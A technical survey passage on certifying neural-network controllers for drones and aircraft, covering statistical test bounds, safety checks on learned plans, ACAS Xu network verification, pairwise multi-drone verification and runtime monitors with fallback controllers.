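The target was a pass rate of at least 99 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. In 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed. Subtracting the statistical error margin of 0.87 percentage points gives a lower bound of 99.00 per cent. The whole procedure, including generating 1.6 million training examples, took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer. The network needed 3 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.71 seconds for the solver.

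If every run passes, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(2/δ)/(2r²) runs to guarantee a failure rate below r with confidence 1 − δ. Because the inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. The exact calculation behind the rule of three requires only enough runs, p, to satisfy (1 − r)ᵖ ≤ δ. The table compares the two methods at 99 per cent confidence.

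| Guaranteed failure rate | Runs needed, Hoeffding | Runs needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,060 | 90 |
| 1% | 26,492 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,649,159 | 4,603 |

Both counts assume the number of runs is fixed in advance. Hertneck and colleagues instead add runs until the test succeeds, which gives a bad network several chances to pass. In their example, the slack in Hoeffding's inequality more than offsets this, but the exact test would need a correction. Either way, the result applies only to starting states drawn from the tested distribution.

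A second way to establish the bound needs no test runs. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) uses *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how fast a function's output can change with its input. Let L₁ and L₂ be the constants of the controller and the network, and suppose every state lies within a distance d of a training example. If the network's error on the examples is at most e, its error anywhere is at most

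e + (L₁ + L₂)d.

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) build a complete design procedure on this idea and test it on a simulated reactor with four state variables. The guarantee is deterministic, but the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of state variables. If L₁ and L₂ are both 4 and the margin left for the second term is 0.1, every state must lie within 0.0125 units of an example, which takes 40 grid points per unit along each axis. A drone moving in a plane has two position and two velocity variables, so covering one unit of each takes 2.6 million examples. Two drones have eight variables and need 6.6 trillion examples.

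*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) derives a network width and depth that are sufficient for a given error bound, and finds that a smaller network can suffice if the permitted error varies with the state.

### The margin for several drones

When two drones drift towards each other, their deviations add up. In the double-integrator example without feedback, each can be 20 cm off after two seconds, so the planner has to keep them 0.7 m apart instead of 0.3 m. Each drone then takes up more than five times as much area. With the feedback described above, 0.35 m is enough. This margin applies to each pair, so it doesn't grow with team size.

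The probability of a failure grows with team size. If each of ten drones exceeds ε in 1 per cent of flights, at least one may do so in up to 10 per cent of team flights. To show a team rate of 1 per cent by testing drones individually, engineers would have to show a rate of 0.1 per cent for each, which takes 100 times as many runs under Hoeffding's inequality. They could instead test the whole team and count a flight as passed only if every drone stays within ε throughout. That takes 26,492 team flights, but the result holds only for the tested team size.

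Missing inputs are a more serious problem, because they set a lower limit on ε. Suppose a planner has access to a neighbour's intended path, and brakes at 1 m/s² if the neighbour will cross the drone's path but doesn't brake if the neighbour will turn away. A policy that receives the same observation in both cases is wrong by at least 0.5 m/s² in one of them. With ε = 0.5 m/s² and the same feedback, the margin for a pair is 25 cm. If the planner swerves left or right at 2 m/s² depending on information the policy lacks, ε must be at least 2 m/s². For a drone with an acceleration limit of 2 m/s², the tightened constraints then leave the planner no usable acceleration.

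A policy with complete information has the same difficulty wherever the planner switches abruptly from left to right, because a continuous network can't reproduce the jump. Alsmeier and colleagues relax the requirement that the controller's output vary smoothly everywhere, but still need the output to behave regularly along the trajectories the system follows.

The margin approach therefore suits a planner that uses the same local inputs as the policy and rarely switches sides. Studt and Schildbach's controller meets the first condition because it relies only on observed states. For a policy that imitates a centralised planner, a uniform error bound small enough to be useful may not exist.

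### Testing each plan and keeping the last safe one

Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, drop the requirement that the network be accurate. Their network outputs a complete plan of ten commands, covering one second for a quadrotor. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It simulates the plan from the current state and checks that it meets every constraint and ends in a *terminal set*, a region around the goal where a simple feedback law keeps the drone safe.
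2. It compares the plan's cost with that of the stored plan, which is the rest of the last accepted plan plus one command from the feedback law.
3. If the new plan passes the check and costs no more, the drone executes its first command. Otherwise it executes the first command of the stored plan.

The stored plan always meets the constraints, for the same reason as in Park and colleagues' recursive feasibility proof. The proof holds for any network, as it does for PRIMER's shared-trajectory check, but this test also checks obstacles and kinodynamic limits.

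The cost comparison also guarantees that the drone eventually reaches its goal, which PRIMER's check does not. The stored plan's cost falls at every step, and only a plan with an equal or lower cost can replace it. However, Hose and colleagues assume that the drone starts with a safe plan that ends near the goal, which a drone about to cross a crowded arena rarely has.

The test used one simulated quadrotor that had to stop close to a wall. When the network flew alone, 84.8 per cent of the runs were safe. In one run the drone crashed into the wall although the network's plans had passed the check for the first 0.6 seconds. With the check, every run was safe, and the drone used the stored plan in 8 per cent of steps. Running the network and checking its plan took 0.2 milliseconds per step in total, about one ten-thousandth of the solver's time.

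These results also show how difficult the margin approach would be here. Hose and colleagues trained the network on 9.6 million problems solved by a controller with a built-in margin for input errors, yet the network produced an admissible plan from only 72 per cent of new starting states.

In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) keep the check but train the network without imitation. They simulate the network's plans and penalise high costs and broken constraints, which needs 130,000 starting states but no solved plans as labels. They also relax the cost test, because near the goal both plans have almost zero cost and the original test rejects good plans over tiny differences. The new test allows a small excess, up to a fraction of the cost incurred in the previous step, which preserves the proof that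 the drone reaches its goal. For a simulated planar vehicle among obstacles, this raised the share of accepted plans from 36 to 98 per cent.

On one simulated quadrotor, the software accepted 99.1 per cent of the network's plans, and the control objective (lower is better) was only 0.1 per cent higher than with the full solver. A drone that never used the network, and followed its initial plan and then the feedback law, also succeeded every time, with an objective only 1.6 per cent higher. The network matters more when the first plan is poor. In a test with a deliberately inefficient initial plan, the objective was 11.2 per cent higher without the network and 0.9 per cent higher with it.

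Both safety proofs assume an exact model and exact measurements. Clement and colleagues also checked the quadrotor's terminal set only at sampled points. All these experiments involved a single vehicle or machine. A second drone would undermine the central argument, because a stored plan stays safe only if no other drone moves into its path. Drones would have to announce their plans and avoid each other's stored plans, as in Robust MADER.

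### SideNet-MPC: the network picks the side

SideNet-MPC is the controller in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* whose network chooses only which side to pass each obstacle on. In the tests, its teacher considers the four most urgent obstacles, so it solves 16 combinations of sides at every step. SideNet-MPC solves at most two: the combination the network proposes and the one the vehicle is already following. It keeps the current combination unless the proposal has a clearly lower objective value, which prevents it from switching back and forth between sides.

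In 100 simulated runs among ten obstacles, most of them moving, the teacher reached the goal without a collision 97 times and SideNet-MPC 90 times. Both succeeded in 88 runs, only the teacher in nine, and only SideNet-MPC in two. If the two were equally likely to succeed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time. SideNet-MPC took 18.6 milliseconds per step on one processor thread, while the teacher took 35.5 milliseconds on sixteen. The network accounts for only about half a millisecond of SideNet-MPC's time, so a faster network would barely shorten each step.

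The network must process obstacles in pairs, because a second obstacle can block the gap beside the first. Its inputs therefore include how wide each gap will be when the vehicle reaches it. In one test, the researchers gradually moved two obstacles apart. The vehicle needs a gap of 3.4 m, and both the teacher and SideNet-MPC started using the gap when it was 3.2 to 3.5 m wide. Networks without the pairwise input never changed sides. In a course with three blocked gaps, they stopped in front of one and stayed there.

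Although a constrained solver computes every command, SideNet-MPC doesn't guarantee safety. Its barrier constraints have slack, so the solver can violate them for a large penalty. If the solver finds no acceptable solution for either combination, the vehicle executes the last solution computed and has no fallback plan. The tests used one planar vehicle and obstacles that did not react to it.

### Learned warm starts

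A solver that searches step by step finishes sooner if it starts close to a solution. In a learned *warm start*, the network supplies the starting point and the solver searches from there. If the solver converges, its plan meets the constraints however poor the network's guess was. But the solver may take too long or fail, so a warm start does not guarantee a plan in time. Hose and colleagues cite a study in which network warm starts increased the average computing time.

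In *Learning-Accelerated Optimization-based Trajectory Planning for Cooperative Aerial-Ground Handover Missions*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a warm start for one drone that picks up a parcel from one moving ground robot. They trained a separate network for each robot on 5,000 solved missions. In simulation, the networks made planning more than three times as fast, and the solver succeeded every time.

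*Flow-Opt* (Idoko, Jadhav and Singh, 2025) plans for tens of robots at once. A flow-matching network generates several candidate sets of trajectories for the whole team, and a solver corrects them in parallel. A second network, trained through the solver, learns to choose starting points that lead the solver to quick solutions. In the experience of Idoko and colleagues, a network trained only to predict the final solution often does poorly on multi-robot problems. The complete method takes a few tens of milliseconds.

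*Flow-Opt* leaves speed and acceleration limits out of the optimisation and meets them afterwards by stretching the trajectories' duration. Slowing a single drone can cause a collision, but a central planner can slow all the drones by the same factor. Each pair then passes through the same relative positions as before, so their smallest distance does not change. Moving obstacles do not slow down with the team, so the trajectories would need to be checked against them again. The separation constraints also apply only at discrete time steps, and the method returns the candidate that comes closest to satisfying them, which may still violate them.

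*Sequential Convex Programming with Filtering-Based Warm-Starting for Continuous-Time Multiagent Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization* (2025) enforces the constraints in continuous time to address the gaps between time steps. It also computes its warm start during planning, without training, because learned warm starts require a large set of solved problems.

### Correcting a whole team's plans

Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023), in *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a single drone among obstacles. The policy plans for each drone as if the others did not exist, and their method then corrects all the plans together. The correction works with any source of plans, so an imitating policy could replace the one trained by reinforcement learning.

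Every 0.1 seconds, a central computer runs the policy forward to plan each drone's next second of flight. It then finds the smallest combined change to the drones' commands that satisfies the constraints. Like Park and colleagues' planner, it separates each pair of drones with a plane, here perpendicular to the line between their planned positions at each time step. The learned plans therefore determine on which side the drones pass each other, and the solver never has to choose.

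The positions are uncertain, so the separation requirement is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of a collision instead of ruling it out. If the error in the distance between two drones is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a risk of at most β requires an extra margin of

σΦ⁻¹(1 − β),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Safaoui and colleagues allow each pair a risk of 1 per cent per plan, or 0.1 per cent for each of its ten steps, so the factor Φ⁻¹ is 3.09. Measurement noise and the disturbance in each step both have a standard deviation of 1 cm per axis. For two drones, σ is 2 cm one step ahead and 4.7 cm ten steps ahead, which gives margins of 6 and 14.5 cm.

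The margin depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If only the mean and variance of the errors are known, the factor rises from 3.09 to 31.6, and the margin at ten steps becomes almost 1.5 m. The risk limits also do little to bound the risk over a whole flight. Six drones form 15 pairs, so a risk of 0.1 per cent per pair allows a total risk of up to 1.5 per cent per step, and a flight lasts more than 200 steps.

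Recursive feasibility requires the plans to end in states from which the drones can still avoid a collision. Safaoui and colleagues enforce this condition only approximately, since they ignore noise after the plan ends. In simulation, their method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with the condition and in 92 without it. A predictive controller with the same safety constraints but no learned plans succeeded in 55 runs without the condition. When the condition was added, its solver failed in every run. Safaoui and colleagues suspect that the learned plans give the solver better separating planes.

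Six Crazyflies also flew at the same height through a 3 m square arena with seven obstacles. None of the drones collided, and each correction took about 0.05 seconds, half the available time. When a simple controller that heads straight for the goal replaced the learned policy, the drones were still safe but took about 70 seconds instead of 21, and one usually got stuck. In separate timing tests with much smaller simulated drones, computing time rose only moderately as the team grew to 24.

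Unlike the single-vehicle methods above, this one has kept several real drones apart, but it needs a central computer that knows every drone's state and goal. In a decentralised version, both drones in a pair would need to use the same separating planes, which depend on both drones' learned plans. Since all the drones could run the same policy, each could work out a neighbour's plan from that neighbour's position, velocity and goal. It could sense the position and velocity, but the neighbour would have to broadcast its goal.

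## Verifying a network before flight: ACAS Xu and decision trees

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a range of inputs, and either proves that the output has some property for every input in that range or finds a counterexample. Test flights check only some of those inputs. Researchers have tested verifiers mostly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Like the drone policies, its networks imitate an optimised teacher, but that teacher is a table of scores instead of a planner.

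### A table compressed into 45 networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). Engineers work out the advisories in advance by modeling an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, as a random process that depends on the advisories. They calculate a score for every advisory in every state, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and store the scores in a table. Seven variables describe a state: the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table covers 120 million states, so it holds 600 million scores.

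The ACAS Xu table of advisory scores takes more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a 2.4 MB network. The network's best-scoring advisory differed from the table's in 2 per cent of states, while decision trees of up to 100 MB differed in more than 6 per cent.

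Training on squared error alone worked badly because the two best advisories often have almost equal scores, and a small error can swap them. A network trained this way reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory and for overestimating the others, which raised the figure to between 90 and 94 per cent.

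Running the network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so the researchers split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. In 10 million simulated encounters, these networks were on average as safe as the table, with 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with the table's 1.47. But an average over random encounters can hide particular situations in which the networks fail.

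### How a verifier handles a network

The hidden layers of these networks consist of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). Each unit calculates a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs and passes on max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units.

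Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose a tiny network receives a neighbour's sideways offset x, between −1 and 1 m, and outputs a speed in m/s. It has two units, and its output is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which equals |x|. The verifier has to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s.

With *interval bounds*, the verifier calculates the range of each unit separately. Both units range from 0 to 1, so the verifier bounds their sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but this bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which never happens.

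The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is inactive and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is inactive and the output again lies between 0 and 1. Both cases meet the limit, so the proof is complete.

Many verifiers bound each unit with straight lines instead of constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives a bound of exactly 1 on the sum, without splitting. In deeper networks the lines fit less well, so the verifier still has to split some units. In this procedure, called *branch and bound*, the verifier calculates bounds, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the calculation for each part.

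### What Reluplex proved and refuted

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Its verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. During the search, the verifier lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs it. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

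The table counts each combination of a property and a network separately.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
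| Six properties, each for a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which the developers considered acceptable. The remaining refutation exposed a real disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

The 41 proofs in the first row took more than four and a half days in total, and one of the single-network proofs took 50 hours. Proof time depends heavily on the range of inputs. Around one test point, proving that the advisory stays the same took six seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and four hours when it could change by 0.1. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so they could not completely rule out rounding errors in the proofs.

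### From single advisories to whole encounters

All these properties are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns a single output of the network. Proving that the network advises a turn when an intruder is dead ahead does not prove that the turn starts early enough, or that the network won't reverse it a few seconds later. A *closed-loop* proof has to include the aircraft's motion and all later advisories. The usual method is *reachability analysis*, which calculates the states that can follow from a set of starting states, or those that can lead to a set of unsafe states.

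Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and have lost vertical separation. For each state, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the positions from which the networks' advisory would have led to that state. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart, where ACAS Xu is not yet active. In the second case, they had found an encounter that the networks fail to resolve.

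Rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks kept the number of cases finite. The method then only has to run the networks on a list of inputs, so it works for any architecture. The assumptions favoured the networks: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

The method still found a near collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to +180 degrees a few seconds before the near collision, and the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. The two angles describe the same direction but are very different numbers as inputs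 to the network.

These encounters are hard to find by simulation. In 150 million random simulations at equal altitude, the networks never failed when their own aircraft flew faster than 138 m/s, but the backward search found a failure at 269 m/s. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it isn't clear whether the table would have avoided these near collisions.

Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft that fly at 305 to 366 m/s, and the proof took 32 minutes. It applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so a real aircraft would have to round them in the same way. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 366 m/s each would cross the 305 m danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Closing this gap would require enlarging the unsafe set, which Bak and Tran suggest as an extension.

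A closed-loop question can sometimes be reduced to an open-loop one. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a *control envelope*, a rule for which commands are allowed in each state. A separate proof shows that any controller that follows the rule is safe forever, so the verifier only has to show that the network always follows it. For a network that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, they proved it safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the regions where it fails in others.

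The barrier condition is another such rule. If a verifier proved that a drone policy satisfies the condition in every state, and the drone moved as the model predicts, the policy would not need a safety filter. With a learned barrier function, the verifier would also have to prove that the barrier is valid.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Checking the ACAS Xu properties is now routine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and refuting 47. The best tools run on graphics processors and combine linear bounds with branch and bound.

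One benchmark in the competition tests whether a learned controller is stable for a quadrotor that moves in a plane. The only tool entered for it solved all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. A second small network approximates the quadrotor's dynamics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

Verification tools can be wrong. In a set of 50 problems where every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, one tool found a counterexample for all 50, while two others wrongly reported proofs in 12 and 18 cases. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that break a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers round numbers differently. For a drone, it would therefore be sensible to prove a slightly stricter property than necessary and to confirm the result with a second tool.

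*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition for July 2026, so the newest tools may be better than these results suggest. These competitions focus on open-loop properties, and Sasaki (2026) describes a complementary competition for closed-loop systems.

### Why several drones are harder

An ACAS Xu network considers one intruder at a time. If there are several, the system scores the advisories for each intruder separately and combines the scores, for example by adding them. A proof about one intruder therefore doesn't cover the combined decision.

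A drone policy usually receives data on all its neighbours at once. Suppose its inputs are the drone's own velocity, the relative position of its goal, and the relative position and velocity of each neighbour. In two dimensions, that makes 8 numbers with one neighbour and 28 with six. A method that divides each number's range into ten intervals would have to check 10⁸ cases for one neighbour and 10²⁸ for six.

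Branch and bound doesn't need such a grid, but it works best when the inputs vary little. Tools can verify some image networks with thousands of inputs because each pixel may change only slightly. A separation proof, however, has to cover every position and velocity a neighbour could have. Over that range, many units can be either active or inactive, so the verifier has to split more of them. A closed-loop proof for two drones also contains two copies of the network. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a property that involves two copies and succeeded only with small networks.

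The set of neighbours also changes during flight. A policy that accepts up to six neighbours needs a proof for each number from zero to six. The proofs must also cover the jump in the input when a neighbour enters or leaves the set, which is similar to the jump in the intruder's angle in ACAS Xu.

Attention layers add another difficulty. Suppose a layer assigns two neighbours weights that always add to 1, and each weight can range from 0.27 to 0.73. If both neighbours contribute the value 1, the output is always 1, but interval bounds treat the weights as independent and give a range of 0.54 to 1.46. Splitting helps less than it does with ReLUs because the weights are curved functions of the inputs, so smaller ranges reduce the error but don't remove it.

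The 2025 competition included verification problems for two small image networks with attention, each with about 70,000 parameters. The best tool settled 62.5 per cent of these problems within 100 seconds each. The tool's developers also designed the benchmark, and left out problems that simpler methods could already settle. The attention policies in *LEARN* and in the distillation study would probably be harder to verify than a plain ReLU network of the same size.

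### When safe pairs make a safe team

Verifying the drones in pairs is one way to limit the size of the problem. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) did this in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* for networks trained on a million examples to imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, a predecessor of ORCA. Calculating a drone's possible positions forwards in time works badly for such policies. If a drone may pass an obstacle on either side, a convex set that contains both outcomes also contains the obstacle, so the verifier can't rule out a collision.

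Their method instead works backwards from collisions. For each pair of drones, it encloses all the relative positions from which they would collide in the next step. If this region lies entirely inside the collision zone, only drones that have already collided can collide next, so a pair that starts outside the zone never collides.

The networks had a mean squared error of 0.001, or a typical velocity error of about 0.03 when the top speed along each axis is 1. The verifier nevertheless found relative positions outside the collision zone from which the drones could collide. The analysis also allowed position measurements to be wrong by half the collision distance, so imitation errors may not have been the main cause.

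For larger teams, Dong and colleagues prove that the whole team is safe if every pair passes this test. This holds only because the test for each pair allows the other drones to be anywhere. Each policy receives the states of all the drones, so checking each pair as if no other drones existed would not prove the team safe.

Suppose three drones fly along a line and must stay at least 0.3 m apart. The middle drone backs away from any approaching drone at that drone's speed. If drones approach from both sides, its two responses cancel and it hovers. The outer drones ignore the middle one but stop when they are 0.5 m from each other. Any two of these drones stay safely apart without the third. When all three meet, the outer drones stop 0.5 m apart with the middle one between them, only 0.25 m from each. A test that includes every possible position of the third drone would detect this violation.

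Including the other drones makes the test stricter than necessary, since it also covers arrangements that never occur in flight. The test also grows with the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair took about five minutes to test. Those agents had not learned to avoid each other, so this experiment measures only computing time. Dong and colleagues leave policies that observe only a drone's surroundings to future work.

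*Assume-guarantee reasoning* avoids analysing the other drones' networks. Each drone's proof assumes that the others follow a certain rule and shows that this drone follows it too. The half-share rule from the distillation study would be suitable. For two single integrators d metres apart, it limits each drone's approach speed to 1.5(d − 0.5) m/s. If all the drones run the same policy, a verifier has to check only one network. The result then applies to a team of any size, as long as the proof covers every number of neighbours a drone can have.

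Drone A's proof can assume that drone B follows the rule, and B's proof can assume the same of A, if each drone's behaviour in one step depends only on what the others did in earlier steps. This isn't circular, because if all the drones have followed the rule so far, they will all follow it in the next step, and in every step after that. The argument fails if one drone doesn't run the verified policy, or if the rule describes only what the drones usually do.

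### Verifying a decision tree instead of the network

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train a simpler model to imitate the network and analyse that model instead. Their simulated drones learn their policies through reinforcement learning and have 200 steps to find three stationary targets on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. In each step, a drone moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within 8 cells.

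A *decision tree* chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the nearest target is within three cells. Farooq and Iqbal trained one tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. In new cases, the trees chose the same action as the network 97.9 per cent of the time with five drones and 96.8 per cent with seven. The tests used features the researchers had designed, such as distances and the number of drones in range. When the trees used only the network's raw observations, agreement was 78.2 per cent.

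Agreement also depended on the type of message, and was only about 85 per cent for policies that exchange continuous numbers instead of a fixed set of messages.

They then translated the trees into a random process with a finite number of states. A *model checker* can calculate the probability of any event in such a process. They tested 18 properties, and the trees for five drones met 16 of them, including all five that concern safety:

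| Safety property | Limit (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1 | 0.3 |
| A drone leaves the area | at most 5 | 2.1 |
| The drones keep their minimum separation throughout | at least 95 | 97.2 |
| The drones block each other permanently | at most 2 | 0.8 |
| The drones stay connected by radio | at least 90 | 94.3 |

The trees failed one property about finding all the targets in time and one about dividing the work. The analysis took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

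Five drones together have too many possible states to check, so the model checker analyses two at a time. The sum of all the pairs' collision probabilities is an upper bound on the team's true collision probability. But each pair's probability depends on how the other drones behave, and Farooq and Iqbal represent those drones with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Assume-guarantee reasoning would require a proof that the drones behave like this model, and there is none. The results are therefore estimates, even though the model checker's calculation is exact.

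Small errors also add up over many pairs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's probability could be wrong by 0.08 percentage points and conclude that the total for seven drones would still be below the 1 per cent limit. But seven drones form 21 pairs, so the errors could add up to 1.68 points, above the limit. With ten drones, a risk of 0.03 per cent for each of the 45 pairs adds up to 1.35 per cent, so the team would fail the test even though every pair seems safe.

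### What links the tree to the network

The calculation applies to the trees, but the drones would fly the network. Farooq and Iqbal prove that if a tree and its network disagree in a fraction ε of states, the network's collision probability over H steps is at most the tree's plus Hε. Here the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the tree and the network would have to agree in more than 99.9965 per cent of states.

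Simulation links the trees to the original networks. The networks had a collision in 0.2 per cent of 10,000 simulated episodes, close to the 0.3 per cent calculated for the trees. On the other safety measures compared, the trees and networks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. One reason for the close match is that only 7 per cent of their disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells.

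These simulations are good evidence that the networks' collision rate is below 1 per cent, and they don't depend on the trees. The trees are more useful for explaining why a drone acts as it does and for estimating how the results would change with different starting positions.

The drones could also run the trees instead of the networks, which would remove this gap. The statistical model of the other drones would still need a proof, and realistic motion would have to replace the grid. Farooq and Iqbal expect that dividing continuous positions and velocities into cells could increase the number of states by a factor of 10 to 100.

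## Monitoring in flight with a fallback controller

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during flight whether a safety condition holds. It only has to assess the drone's current state, while a verifier has to cover every input the policy might receive. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001, an unverified controller flies the drone and a monitor checks at short intervals whether it may continue. If it may not, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Unlike GLAS, which blends two commands, Simplex gives one controller full control at a time.

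The unverified controller can be a neural policy, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how it computes its commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents Simplex as a way to limit a network's control over the system when complete verification isn't possible. The module that switched off the load-carrying drones at 0.4 m was also a runtime monitor, though its fallback was very crude.

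### When the monitor must act

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the drones apart. Suppose the monitor runs every Δ seconds and the fallback may need up to another Δ to take effect. If the monitor lets the policy continue at one check, the policy may stay in control for up to 2Δ before the fallback can take over. The monitor can therefore let the policy continue only if the fallback could still prevent a collision after that time, whatever the policy commands in the meantime.

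For two drones flying head-on, let d be their distance, w their closing speed, a each drone's maximum acceleration and t the time until the fallback acts. In the worst case, both accelerate towards each other for a time t. The gap shrinks by wt + at², and the closing speed rises to w + 2at. Braking then takes another (w + 2at)²/(4a). To stay at least D apart, the drones need

d ≥ D + w²/(4a) + 2wt + 2at².

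With D = 0.3 m, a = 2 m/s², Δ = 0.1 s and each drone flying at 1 m/s, the threshold is 1.76 m. If verified software caps each drone's speed at 1 m/s, the policy can't accelerate them further, and the threshold falls to 1.2 m. The table shows what happens under this cap when the monitor allows for two intervals and when it allows for only one.

| Time (s) | Allowing for 2Δ (threshold 1.2 m) | Allowing for Δ (threshold 1.0 m) |
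|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 m apart, policies continue | 1.25 m apart, policies continue |
| 0.1 | 1.05 m apart, monitors order the fallback | 1.05 m apart, policies continue |
| 0.2 | 0.85 m apart, drones start braking | 0.85 m apart, monitors order the fallback |
| 0.3 | 0.67 m apart, still braking | 0.65 m apart, drones start braking |
| 0.7 | Stopped 0.35 m apart | Already closer than 0.3 m |

Running the monitor less often requires a larger threshold. With Δ = 0.2 s, the threshold would be 1.6 m, and the fallback would take over in many encounters that the policy could have resolved.

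### SOTER: the rule as a programming framework

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the two-interval rule into a programming framework for robots. The programmer supplies the unverified controller, the fallback, the interval Δ and a set of safe states, and the compiler generates the monitor.

The fallback must be able to keep the drone in the safe set indefinitely from any state in it. The safe set must therefore exclude states from which the drones can no longer stop in time. In the example above, the safe set begins at 0.8 m for a closing speed of 2 m/s.

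The monitor returns control to the policy only in a smaller set of "safer" states, from which no command can take the drone out of the safe set within 2Δ. This prevents the drone from switching straight back to the fallback. The fallback must also always bring the drone to one of these states eventually, not for safety but so that the policy can resume its mission.

The proof shows that while the policy is in control, no sequence of commands can take the drones out of the safe set before the next check. If the monitor finds at that check that 2Δ of safe flight remain, the policy continues, and at least Δ will remain at the following check. Otherwise the monitor triggers the fallback, which starts before the remaining Δ runs out. The only property of the policy that the proof uses is the range of commands it can output.

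In one test, a simulated drone flew between four points in 10 seconds with the unverified controller alone, but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the fallback alone and 14 with the monitor switching between them. Desai and colleagues also put a monitor on the battery, which triggers a landing when the charge, minus the most the drone could use in 2Δ, is no longer enough to land from its maximum height.

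They then simulated 104 hours of flight over a city, about 1,500 km in total. The unverified controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time, and fallbacks took over 109 times to avert a possible failure. There were 34 crashes, about one every three hours. In every case the monitor had triggered the fallback, but the operating system ran it too late. If these crashes are not among the 109 takeovers, almost a quarter of all interventions failed.

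The theorem assumes that every program runs on schedule, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent them but did not test one. The obstacles were also stationary and fully mapped, and there was no wind.

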